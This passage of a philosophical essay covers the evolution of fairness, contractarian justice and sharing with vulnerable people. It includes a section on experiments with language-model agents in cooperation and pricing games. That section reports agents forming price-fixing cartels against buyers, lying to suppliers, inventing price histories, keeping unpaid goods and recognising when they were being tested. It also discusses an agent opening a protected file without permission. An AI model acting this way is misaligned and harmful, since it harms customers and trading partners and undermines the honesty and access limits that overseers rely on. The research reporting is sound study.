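Torsell gets a more hopeful result with random meetings and hidden preferences. His players play the Nash demand game with 10 units and demands of 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Selfish players care only about their own share. For fair-minded players,

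utility = own share − *α* × (difference between the two shares),

where *α* measures how much they dislike inequality, whichever side it favours. In the main case *α* is 0.25, so a fair-minded player who gets 2.5 while her partner gets 7.5 values the result at only 1.25.

Each player spends a lifetime of 50 rounds bargaining with one random partner. Both start with random guesses about what the other will demand, revise them after each round, and choose the demand with the highest expected utility. The units they collect determine how many offspring they have, and the offspring inherit their preferences. Two players who split equally in every round would collect 250 units each, but the actual averages were lower.

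| | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player collects** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair-minded player collects** | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more than selfish ones whether their partner is fair-minded or selfish. They therefore take over from any starting share, however small, whenever types that earn more spread faster. Gauthier's constrained maximizers, by contrast, had to be common before constraint benefited them. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players. The fair-minded type took over in 990 of them, and the other ten all started with a very large majority of selfish players.

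One cause is that fair-minded players are stubborn. If a selfish player is sure that his partner won't demand 2.5, he settles for 2.5 once he thinks the chance of facing a demand for 7.5 is above one half. A fair-minded player in the same position holds out for 5 until she thinks that chance is above five in seven, and her partner often learns to ask for 5 in the meantime. Her stubbornness somewhat resembles Gauthier's narrow compliance, except that her partner learns of it from her demands and doesn't have to read her character. Unequal splits in mixed pairs favoured the fair-minded player about three times as often as the selfish one, so some of her success comes from unequal outcomes, which she dislikes.

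The other cause is that two fair-minded players settle down sooner, after about 3 rounds on average compared with 6 for two selfish players, so they waste fewer units on failed bargains.

With *α* at 0.25, both types have the same three Nash equilibria, so a theorist who looked only at equilibria and ignored learning would have no reason to expect either type to do better. Torsell notes that Kim and Lee (2023), who didn't model learning in this way, found that a dislike of inequality could evolve when players knew each other's types, but not reliably when they were unsure. The fair-minded players' advantage nearly vanishes when the unequal demands are 4 and 6. Two fair-minded players then average 223 each, while players in every other pairing average 222.

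Torsell's populations contain only two types, and they play only one game. He says that a dislike of inequality might be harmful in other games, and that the model doesn't predict how common it is among real people. In the model, though, egalitarian motives can beat selfish ones even when nobody can see anyone else's motives and like types meet no more often than chance would predict.

### A device for choosing among equilibria

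Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) argues that the sense of fairness evolved for a different purpose: to help people who deal with each other repeatedly settle on one stable arrangement without fighting over it. They need some way to choose because, under the folk theorem, so many stable arrangements are possible.

*The Origins of Fair Play* begins with food sharing. A vampire bat is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without a meal, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, especially one that has helped it before. Early human foragers had a similar reason to insure each other. If two foragers agree before a hunt on how to share the catch, neither knows who will come home with nothing, so both want terms the unlucky one would accept.

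This is close to Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles behind the veil of ignorance. But Rose imagines herself without food, whereas Rawls would have her imagine being Bill. Binmore suggests that family life gave people the ability to imagine being someone else. Evolution leads animals to give some weight to their relatives' survival. A full cousin's survival, for example, gets about an eighth of the weight they give their own. People could then treat strangers as honorary relatives, with weights that came from culture. Binmore calls these weights social indices.

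Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, gives the resulting rule for dividing a surplus:

Rose's gain ÷ Rose's index = Bill's gain ÷ Bill's index.

Binmore argues that if nothing outside the group could force people to keep a bargain, they would arrive at a rule under which gains are measured from the existing state of affairs and whoever has the larger index gets more. With an outside enforcer, they would maximize a weighted total instead.

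Power affects the division through both the indices and the starting point. Binmore expects the indices to shift over time until the fair division matches the Nash solution, which is what hard bargaining would have produced. In Rose and Bill's business, the Nash solution was 50 for her and 25 for him, so her index would end up twice his. If the starting point were instead one where she had gained 20 by force and left him at −10, the same indices would give her 70 and him 15, and both might sincerely call this fair. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, quotes Binmore's remark that the indices reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure".

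Binmore accepts this consequence. He thinks fairness evolved to balance power and can't replace power, and he asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times. Gauthier's proviso was supposed to rule out gains from force, but a sense of fairness that evolved the way Binmore describes would not rule them out.

Binmore's evidence comes mainly from anthropology. Hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, from the Kalahari to Greenland, had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Binmore thinks people shared because their neighbours watched them and would punish them if they didn't, not because they were generous. They hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that if neighbours watched each other this reliably, it is hard to see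 why intuitions about justice evolved at all. Binmore can answer that people needed these intuitions to know which arrangement to enforce, though a simple custom might have been enough for that.

Sugden makes a similar point in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the first to arrive goes first because everyone has learned to expect it, and people come to regard breaking this rule as unfair. The drivers don't imagine swapping identities and then bargain. If Sugden is right, different societies could have fairness norms that share no underlying structure. Binmore replies that fairness norms are a special kind of convention. His theory predicts that in every well-established society, the norms people actually use should respond in the same direction to differences in need, ability, effort and status, though the exact shares may vary between societies.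 Testing this prediction could help settle the disagreement.

### Competing to be chosen

People also choose whom to deal with, which Alger and Weibull deliberately left out of their model. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that this choice made humans fair. Suppose Rose keeps 7 of every 10 units she produces with a partner. Her partners will leave as soon as they find someone who offers them 5. If she keeps only 3, she will have plenty of partners but earn less than she could. When everyone has equally good alternatives, the best policy is to offer about half.

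Partner choice hurt fair players in the simulations by D'Arms and his colleagues, where modest players accepted any partner. Here, modest players can also look for a better partner, provided they know how others have behaved and have other partners available.

Le Pargneux describes a later version of the theory, by André and colleagues, in which people weigh immediate gains against damage to their reputation. In this version, the moral sense computes a generalized form of the Nash solution and makes people feel obliged to respect it. Since that solution depends on what each side would get without a deal, a partner with poor alternatives can still get a small share that everyone considers right.

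*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when people can choose their partners, the preferences that prevail bring like types together and lead them to cooperate efficiently. When people can't see each other's preferences, only a strong bias towards one's own kind, which the paper calls parochialism, will prevail.

### Beings who are never players

All of these motives arose from interactions in which the other party could also act. Alger and Weibull prove that when a player's payoff doesn't depend on what the other does, selfish agents do as well as anyone, whatever the value of *σ*. In such cases, agents with any *κ* behave selfishly. In the coin-toss example, Rose gives to Bill because a rule of giving would have helped her if she had been poor. If Bill had been certain to be poor, the same rule could only have left her with fewer units, and even an agent with *κ*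 = 1 would have kept them all.

A dislike of inequality looks more promising, since a fair-minded player doesn't care why her partner has less. But giving away one unit lowers her own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so she will do it only if *α* is above 1/2. In a dictator game with 10 units, she would keep everything at *α* = 0.25, the value in Torsell's main case, and give away half at *α* = 1. Players with an *α* of 1 collect 12 to 15 units more in a lifetime than selfish players do with the same partners, but each gift of 5 to someone who can't repay it reduces that advantage. Four such gifts in a lifetime would leave them worse off than selfish players, and selection would then favor the selfish players. Generosity of this kind can survive as a by-product of fairness between partners, but only if the occasions for it are rare or the gifts are small.

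Binmore's rule gives the powerless nothing beyond what they already have. If Bill can neither contribute nor threaten, Rose gains nothing from a deal with him. His gain must be proportional to hers, so it is also zero, however large his index is. The insurance behind the rule would cover a hunter who breaks his leg, because any hunter might, but not someone who could never have hunted. Binmore allows that people sometimes apply a family rule to outsiders by mistake, but he expects selection to remove the mistake unless it happens to produce a new equilibrium. Relatives are better placed, because the weight evolution gives their survival doesn't depend on what they do in return.

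Partner choice may protect outsiders indirectly, because potential partners can see how outsiders are treated. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, argues that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, and that people also invest in behaviour that makes them attractive as partners. Someone who sees Rose kick a dog may decide not to go into business with her, so she has a selfish reason to treat dogs well. How far this protects the dog depends on what onlookers infer from the kick. In a town where everyone kicks dogs but deals honestly with each other, people would learn nothing about Rose as a partner from seeing her kick one.

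## Experiments with AI agents that trade and bargain

Agents in evolutionary models can do only what their designers' formulas allow. Language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of human text, can read the rules of a game, reason about an opponent and propose terms. Researchers have tested them in many of the same games.

### Agreeing on a letter

The easiest thing to agree on is a convention that nobody has a reason to oppose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

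With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, although all were equally good, and the favourites differed from model to model. The bias appeared even in models that showed no preference among the letters on their first move, and it developed as the agents reacted to their early successes and failures. So separate groups of the same model tend to reach the same convention, while groups of different models may not.

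Ashery and colleagues could also overturn a convention by adding enough agents who always used a different letter. The whole group then switched to that letter, though it took more such agents to displace a favoured one. These experiments concern agreement where no agent has a stake in which letter wins.

### Cooperating when it pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents also have a reason to cheat. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's 2025 tournaments, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 and the other player got 0. With these payoffs, the threat to stop cooperating can deter a selfish player only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The tournaments showed that Google's and OpenAI's models respond differently to short matches.

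Most of the tournaments started with 24 players, two using each of ten classic strategies and two run by each of two language models. Successful types then multiplied over five phases. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 95.7%. GPT-4o mini, which cooperated more readily than even a constrained maximizer would, had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. In a tournament with longer matches and more language models, Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time.

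Two other studies, both from 2024, had also found large differences between models. In Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes's donor game, where players can give to people who can't repay them directly, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, but groups of GPT-4o didn't. In GovSim, a simulation of fisheries and other shared resources, most models used up the resource.

Newer models still tend to cooperate in repeated play. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models and reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that cooperation eroded when agents could see more of the past. The study used seven openly available models and four dilemmas, and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds. The agents knew that the chance of another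 round with the same partners was very high, typically 99%. This result raises a problem for Millidge, who lists a memory of who did what among the conditions for cooperative norms.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with only one round of play and instructions to maximize their own points. The five newer models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, cheated almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

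Tewolde and colleagues then changed the conditions. In some games, the same partners met again, with an 80% chance of another round. In others, agents met new partners and could see their records. Agents could also hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign a binding contract. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone cheats and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results when more successful models spread under the replicator dynamics.

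| Conditions | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner again | 59% | 99% |
| New partners with known records | 23–32% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition drove out the more cooperative models in single rounds, but it drove out those that cheated under rules that let models gain from cooperating.

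The contracts are the closest thing here to Gauthier's bargain. Each agent drafted one, all of them voted, and the winner took effect. Suppose two players get 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by cheating, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim 0. A contract could make a lone cheat pay the victim 2. Cheating a cooperator would then yield 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a cheat would yield 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did. The models were good at reaching such agreements, but they didn't have to be trustworthy, because the experiment enforced the payments, as Hobbes's common power would.

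Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In his reply to the Foole, Hobbes assumes the opposite, that people are more willing to cooperate with someone who has kept their word.

Tewolde and colleagues also used a language model to classify the reasons the agents gave. Most concerned the agent's own payoff or what the other players would rationally do. The agents almost never cited dislike of inequality or conformity to social norms. This isn't surprising, since they were instructed to maximize their own points, but it means their cooperation doesn't show any concern for fairness.

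### Sellers who avoid price wars

Two rival shops are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Both do well if they keep prices high, but each can win customers by charging less. When the shops cooperate, their customers pay the higher prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. They were told to maximize long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding. On a scale where each product costs 1 to make, the Nash equilibrium price for a single round was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents' prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69 when the instructions mentioned the advantage of undercutting, and were higher when the instructions only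 stressed profit. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-only version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average was 1.79.

The agents' notes rarely mentioned price wars, and then mostly as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues tested whether this concern affected prices by resetting runs to an earlier round and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. Agents also tended to lower or raise their prices after a rival did the same. This kind of reciprocity can also keep Rose and Bill swapping caps every day, and here it worked without any spoken agreement.

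For the sellers, this is successful cooperation. By charging buyers 0.32 more for each unit, the GPT-5.2 agents earned an average profit of 27.2, compared with 22.3 at the single-round equilibrium.

How much buyers lose depends heavily on how firms set up their agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied agents setting prices for two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. The surplus is the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they cost to make. Buyers kept only 15% of it when the agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, but 95% when the agents saw summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds.

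Sellers who cooperate against buyers may still divide the profit unequally. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, two GPT-5.6 Terra agents charged the maximum price almost every round and split the profit equally. In another, with the model's reasoning switched on, the price stayed nearly as high but one seller took 96% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run, so they show only that both divisions can occur.

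In richer simulations, agents can also talk to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, puts models in charge of rival vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this test and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

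Fable 5 also tried to improve its bargaining position. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, which made its own disagreement point look better. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices, which would have made the competitor's disagreement point worse.

Claude Opus 5 behaved more like the Foole. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

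In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the next three models, though all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

A broken truce between sellers, such as Opus 5's, usually means lower prices, so buyers are better off when sellers can't trust each other. This is a reason not to treat morality as simply cooperation, which would make Opus 5's broken truces a moral failure. Gauthier's constrained maximizers would be more dangerous to buyers, because they could keep a cartel going even when each was tempted to undercut the others.

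A contractarian can reply that the cartel is the wrong agreement to look at. Buyers have money that sellers want, and they would never accept a rule that let sellers fix prices, so a bargain that included everyone would forbid price-fixing, as antitrust laws do. This is a good reply, but it depends on buyers being in the bargain. Gauthier's proviso might not protect them if they were left out, since someone who pays $3 for water is still better off than if the sellers didn't exist. Buyers can at least vote for antitrust laws or take their money elsewhere, but the reply doesn't cover outsiders who have neither votes nor money.

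### How much this says about convergence

These models learned from text full of human norms, including arguments about fairness, advice on avoiding price wars and decades of writing on the prisoner's dilemma, so they didn't have to discover cooperation for themselves. Their developers then trained them further to give responses that people liked. If the models all behaved the same way, this might show only that they had similar training.

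Fish and colleagues say that nobody knows what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. They suggest that published antitrust cases might teach models to price this way. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models weren't just reproducing their training text, because models with access to the same literature played differently and adjusted to their opponents. This is decent evidence that the models reasoned about the game, but it doesn't show that they would have reached similar norms without human examples.

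The differences between models are stronger evidence against the convergence claim than the similarities are for it. If agents with such similar training can disagree about whether to cooperate in a short match, agents with less in common would presumably disagree more. The bargaining results also count against the claim, since sellers left buyers with 15% of the surplus under one set-up and 95% under another.

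Competition also didn't shape what the models valued, because selection in *CoopEval* changed how common each model was but not the models themselves. Simple learners in simulated populations aren't taught by humans, but they can't discuss terms or draft a contract. A better test would use agents that can do both, keep human norms out of their training, and let them develop through competition with each other.

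Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2 running a vending machine. The model recognized the benchmark and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that its trading partners were fake. An agent might cheat customers more readily if it thinks they are imaginary, or it might behave better if it thinks someone is grading it.

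### Simulating the bargain

Developers could build AI agents to look for terms that everyone affected would accept, instead of waiting to see what norms the agents reach. Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). They call their view contractualism, but they describe a contract as something self-interested agents join because each expects to gain, and this is closer to Gauthier's account than to Scanlon's.

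Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since that is rarely possible, Levine and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. An AI system can simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or follow a rule that people would probably have agreed to. It should choose whichever method has the highest expected value of

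(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person *N*) − cost of the method.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of people's gains, each measured from what that person would have without cooperation. The resources used include computing time and the effort of finding out what people want.

Suppose an AI agent needs a protected file on a shared drive and can't reach the collaborator who owns it. The usual rule is to ask first, but if opening the file would help everyone, including the owner, a simulated negotiation may show that the owner would agree. Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases roughly like this. In half of them the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone involved.

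Levine and colleagues tested four models with different prompts. Simulating bargaining almost always gave the right answer but used the most text. Following rules used little text but did badly on the hard cases. Models that first chose a method to suit the case came out in between on both accuracy and amount of text. The researchers wrote the answer key themselves, assuming that the best answer is the one that maximizes mutual benefit, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory but doesn't test whether the theory is right.

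An AI seller built this way shouldn't join a cartel, because buyers are among the people affected, and a price above the competitive one would leave them worse off than if the sellers hadn't cooperated. Simulation also helps people who are absent from a negotiation, like the owner of the file, or who can't speak for themselves.

The formula in Levine and colleagues' proposal doesn't help people who have no bargaining power, and the main text doesn't discuss them. If Rose can take all 10 units of something whatever Bill does, any share for him would leave her worse off, so the formula gives him nothing, much as Binmore's rule does. If the starting point were instead that neither had taken anything, the formula would give them 5 each. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, much as Gauthier's proviso does, but this doesn't protect Bill, because Rose can take everything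 without an agreement.

One of their methods that need less computation could protect Bill. The AI system would give each person's welfare a fixed weight, and Levine and colleagues call equal weights a reasonable default. A system that weighted Rose's and Bill's welfare equally would have a reason to give Bill a share, since a few units probably matter more to someone who has none. But the weights are supposed to approximate what the parties would agree to, and Rose would have no selfish reason to agree to equal ones.

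## Vanderschraaf's case for sharing with people who cannot contribute

A person who can take everything has no selfish reason to leave others a share. But someone who is strong this year may be too ill to work next year. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that people who foresee this could agree on rules that also provide for those who will never work.

### Two ways of being vulnerable

Gauthier's theory belongs to a family called justice as mutual advantage, on which justice is a set of rules that benefits everyone who follows it. The vulnerability objection to these theories has four steps:

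1. On such a theory, only people who contribute to the cooperative surplus have a claim of justice to a share of it.
2. Some people can't contribute.
3. So, on such a theory, justice gives these people nothing.
4. Any real account of justice would give them something, so the theory is wrong.

In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf (2018) agrees that a theory that gives the vulnerable nothing would be "no proper account of justice at all", but he rejects step 1. The people he counts as vulnerable include infants, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. Infants usually contribute later and old people usually contributed earlier, so lifelong disability is the hardest case.

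Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that people can be vulnerable in two ways. They may be unable to add to the surplus, which in practice means adding less than they need to take out. They may also be unable to threaten it. People restrain themselves towards those who could harm them in return for the same restraint, but they gain nothing from such a deal with someone who couldn't harm them.

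A healthy man who refuses to work is not vulnerable in the second way. He can still steal from his neighbours, so they have a reason to include him in a rule against theft. But such a rule doesn't provide food, and a person who can't get food by her own efforts needs a share of what others produce as well as their restraint.

Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, argues that rules restraining people can be mutually advantageous even when the parties are not roughly equal in power. If so, weakness alone need not exclude anyone from justice. But the stronger side must still benefit from the rules, so the argument doesn't extend to people who have nothing to give.

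Vanderschraaf thinks the definition of mutual advantage allows sharing with people who cannot contribute. On his account, everyone who follows the rules must be better off than if nobody did. Each member must also expect others to restrain themselves towards her if she follows the rules, and to stop doing so if she breaks them. Someone who can't pursue her interests at all neither follows nor breaks the rules, so these conditions don't determine what she gets. Other theorists add what he calls the Contribution Requirement, which limits shares to contributors, but Vanderschraaf would require contributions only from people who can make them.

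### The Provider–Recipient game

To show that self-interested people could live by this weaker demand, Vanderschraaf uses a game that appears in both *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) and *Strategic Justice*. Members of a community meet in pairs for an indefinite number of rounds, with new partners each time. A round goes like this:

1. Chance makes one person in each pair the provider, who produces something useful such as food. The other is the recipient, who may be active or inactive in that round.
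2. If the recipient is active, the provider offers a share. The recipient can accept it or destroy the whole good, as in an ultimatum game.
3. If the recipient is inactive, the provider hands over as much or as little as she likes, as in a dictator game.

Most members take every role at some point. A few are always inactive, and they represent people who are vulnerable all their lives.

Suppose a community has 100 members and 10 of them are always inactive. In each round, 50 of the 90 ordinary members are providers and the other 40 are recipients, half of them active and half inactive. Suppose a whole good is worth 100 to whoever gets it and half of it is worth 70, because the first half of a meal matters more to a hungry person than the second. The table shows what people get per round on average.

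| Providers give half to | Ordinary member | Always inactive member |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55.6 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 64.4 | 0 |
| Everyone | 70 | 70 |

In the middle row, for example, an ordinary member gets 70 in the four ninths of rounds when she shares with an active recipient or is an active recipient herself. She gets 100 in the three ninths when her recipient is inactive, and nothing in the two ninths when she is inactive. Under the third rule, she gives up 30 whenever she provides for an inactive person, but gets 70 when she would otherwise get nothing. The third rule is therefore the best of the three for her, even though she also feeds ten people who will never feed her.

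The result depends on how much half a good is worth. If it were worth only 50, ordinary members would get 50 by sharing with everyone and 55.6 by sharing only with active recipients. With these numbers, half must be worth more than 60% of the whole for ordinary members to do better by sharing with everyone.

Eriksson reports a less favourable case from the book, in which a person's recipients are always inactive when she is the provider. She still benefits from universal sharing if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. That figure fits a half share worth about 71% of the whole. If she provides whenever she is active, universal sharing gives her 71% of a good's value in every round. The other rule gives her the full value only in the rounds when she provides, so she averages less than 71% if she is inactive more than 29% of the time.

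Selfish providers would still be tempted to keep everything when the recipient can't retaliate, so the other members have to punish them. Everyone starts innocent, and a person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and reject any offer from a guilty one.

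Suppose Rose meets an inactive recipient, keeps the whole good and gains 30. Nobody will share with her again, and active recipients will destroy whatever she produces. She will get something only when she provides for an inactive person, which happens in a third of rounds, so her average falls from 70 to 33.3. If the chance of another round is at least 45%, she does no better by cheating. Permanently inactive people benefit from these punishments without carrying them out, and they can never become guilty because they never provide.

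### What the others gain by excluding them

Now suppose everyone can tell who will always be inactive. The other 90 could keep the same strategy, except that nobody would become guilty by refusing to share with those ten. An ordinary member provides for one of the ten in a ninth of rounds, and she would get 100 in those rounds instead of 70. Her average would rise from 70 to 73.3, while theirs would fall from 70 to 0.

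Eriksson objects that although Vanderschraaf shows ordinary members would rather share with all inactive people than with none, they would do even better to share only with those who will be active again. Threats of punishment can't settle which rule members would choose, because such threats would support either one. She says Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would set up a system that punished them for neglecting the permanently vulnerable.

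The ten excluded people lose a total of 700 each round, while the other 90 gain only 300. A utilitarian would object, but an egoist has no reason to add up other people's losses.

People might mistake someone who is only ill for someone who is permanently inactive. When a provider wrongly excludes him, she gains 30 and he loses 70, and she could be the one wrongly excluded next time. In this community, exclusion would still benefit ordinary members unless they made this mistake in more than three of every eight cases. If only one member in a hundred were permanently inactive, a mistake rate of just over 3% would eliminate the benefit.

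Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled. But she suggests that over evolutionary time, keeping track of such differences may not have been worth the trouble, which could explain why people feel they should share with everyone. This seems a plausible account of how the feeling arose, but it gives an egoist no reason to act on the feeling once he can easily tell who is severely disabled. It also offers the least protection to people with the most obvious disabilities.

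Another reply is that the people said to be unable to contribute do contribute. Eriksson agrees that many disabled people do. Stephen Hawking did a great deal for physics, and a person who can't walk is less disabled in a town with ramps than in one with stairs. But self-interested people would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if they expected to get back more than they spent, and even with that help, some people would cost more than they contributed.

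Some people who cannot contribute have relatives who would share with them anyway. In the example, a provider would give half to an inactive person without any threat of punishment if she weighted that person's welfare at more than three sevenths of her own. Most parents would give their child's welfare that much weight. But parents die, and not everyone has someone else who loves them. Vanderschraaf doesn't want to rest the case on love, because that would make justice partial.

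Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf can drop the Contribution Requirement only by bringing in a moral assumption. Vanderschraaf had accused Gauthier of much the same thing. He thought property rights were part of what an agreement has to produce, so by starting the bargain with them Gauthier assumed "too much of the moral structure he aspires to develop". Eriksson answers that asking people to contribute only if they can is also a moral idea. It is attractive because most people already think nobody should go hungry for something they can't help, but a self-interested bargainer needn't agree.

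### Whether possible inclusion is enough

Vanderschraaf claims to have shown only that rational, self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, not that they will. Whether this is enough depends on which objection he is answering. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes the objections that such a theory can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

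The game provides one example of protection, which is enough to answer the claim that protection is impossible. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage can't guarantee protection, and says its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. He thinks the worry that protection is unlikely calls for more research into what makes communities include vulnerable people and what makes people vulnerable.

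Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, argues that Vanderschraaf's example doesn't address the objection. Critics hold that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, whether or not they are vulnerable. An example in which a community happens to include vulnerable people doesn't show that it must include them.

A theory can imply that a community acts unjustly when it excludes its disabled members, even though Van Schoelandt is right that no theory can guarantee good behaviour. In the example, the rules that give ordinary members 70 and 73.3 are both stable, and both leave every contributor better off than if nobody shared. If justice is whatever rule the contributors settle on, a community that adopts the second rule treats nobody unjustly.

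Van Schoelandt notes that vulnerable people might receive the benefits of justice only because their neighbours owe it to each other to provide those benefits. In the game, Rose feeds an inactive man because the other members will punish her if she doesn't. He gets the food, but it is less clear that she owes it to him.

Vanderschraaf has a different worry. In the 2011 paper, he concludes that without the Contribution Requirement his theory threatens to be "too inclusive", since it might also extend to embryos and some animals. The ten permanently inactive people in the example get a share because they are defined as members from the start. Innocence requires only never having refused to share, so a being that can never act would also qualify if the community counted it as a member. The game therefore doesn't specify how a community should decide who its members are.

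### Humanity without justice

Sugden thinks people have an obligation to share with the vulnerable, but he calls it an obligation of humanity. He compares Vanderschraaf's game to a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection when one of them was ill or injured.

In Sugden's model of this practice, a sick worker gets help only if he is in good standing. He loses his standing by refusing to contribute when he should, and regains it the next time he makes a required contribution. The model can also include people who fall ill as often as the others but can never contribute, and whom everyone treats as always in good standing. If these people are few and the game is likely to continue, each worker does best by contributing to their collections too, provided that everyone else does.

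Sugden accepts this result but denies that the relationship is mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid starting with pairs of people, such as two farmers who help each other bring in the harvest. A self-interested farmer wouldn't make that agreement with someone who could never help him.

But once the practice exists, people may easily extend it. The rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute becomes the rule that they should contribute *if they can*. The workers' insurance scheme is vital to each of them, and it would be inhumane to shut others out because of something that isn't their fault. The workers change the rule out of sympathy, and each then follows it out of self-interest.

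Sugden argues that Hume took obligations of humanity as seriously as those of justice. He cites the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where Hume says that a rich man has a moral obligation to give part of what he doesn't need to people in need. Hume also says a father has a duty to care for his children, and Sugden assumes that Hume considered this as strict as the duty to repay a debt. In Hume's time, the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. On Hume's account, people feel sympathy for a hungry child directly, but they approve of repaying a debt to a rich man only because they see the value of the general rule.

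In a Swedish article, Eriksson (2024) writes that many people find it deeply unjust to leave disabled people to depend on others' changing goodwill. Sugden partly answers this, because a tax or an established convention doesn't depend on how anyone feels on a particular day. But the parties would still need goodwill to include the vulnerable in the scheme, and a contractarian can't assume that they have any.

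### Insurance against becoming disabled

Like Binmore's foragers, self-interested people have a reason to insure each other against misfortunes that could happen to any of them, including disability. Eriksson cites Lawrence Becker's *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005) in connection with the idea that such people might agree to a social insurance scheme.

Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of losing the ability to work, and those who can work earn 100. Let the value of an income be its square root, so that half an income is worth about 71% as much as a whole one. Without insurance, each person's expected value is 0.9 × √100, or 9. If every worker pays 10 into a fund for those who can't work, everyone ends up with 90, which is worth about 9.5. Everyone would therefore join out of self-interest, even if they didn't care about each other.

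But this assumes that people don't know their own risks. If Rose learns that her chance of becoming disabled is 1%, she can expect 9.9 without insurance, so she will refuse to pay 10. Anyone who knows their risk is below about 5% does better to stay out. As they leave, those who remain have to pay more. If insurers charge according to risk, someone disabled from birth would have to pay as much as he could ever receive.

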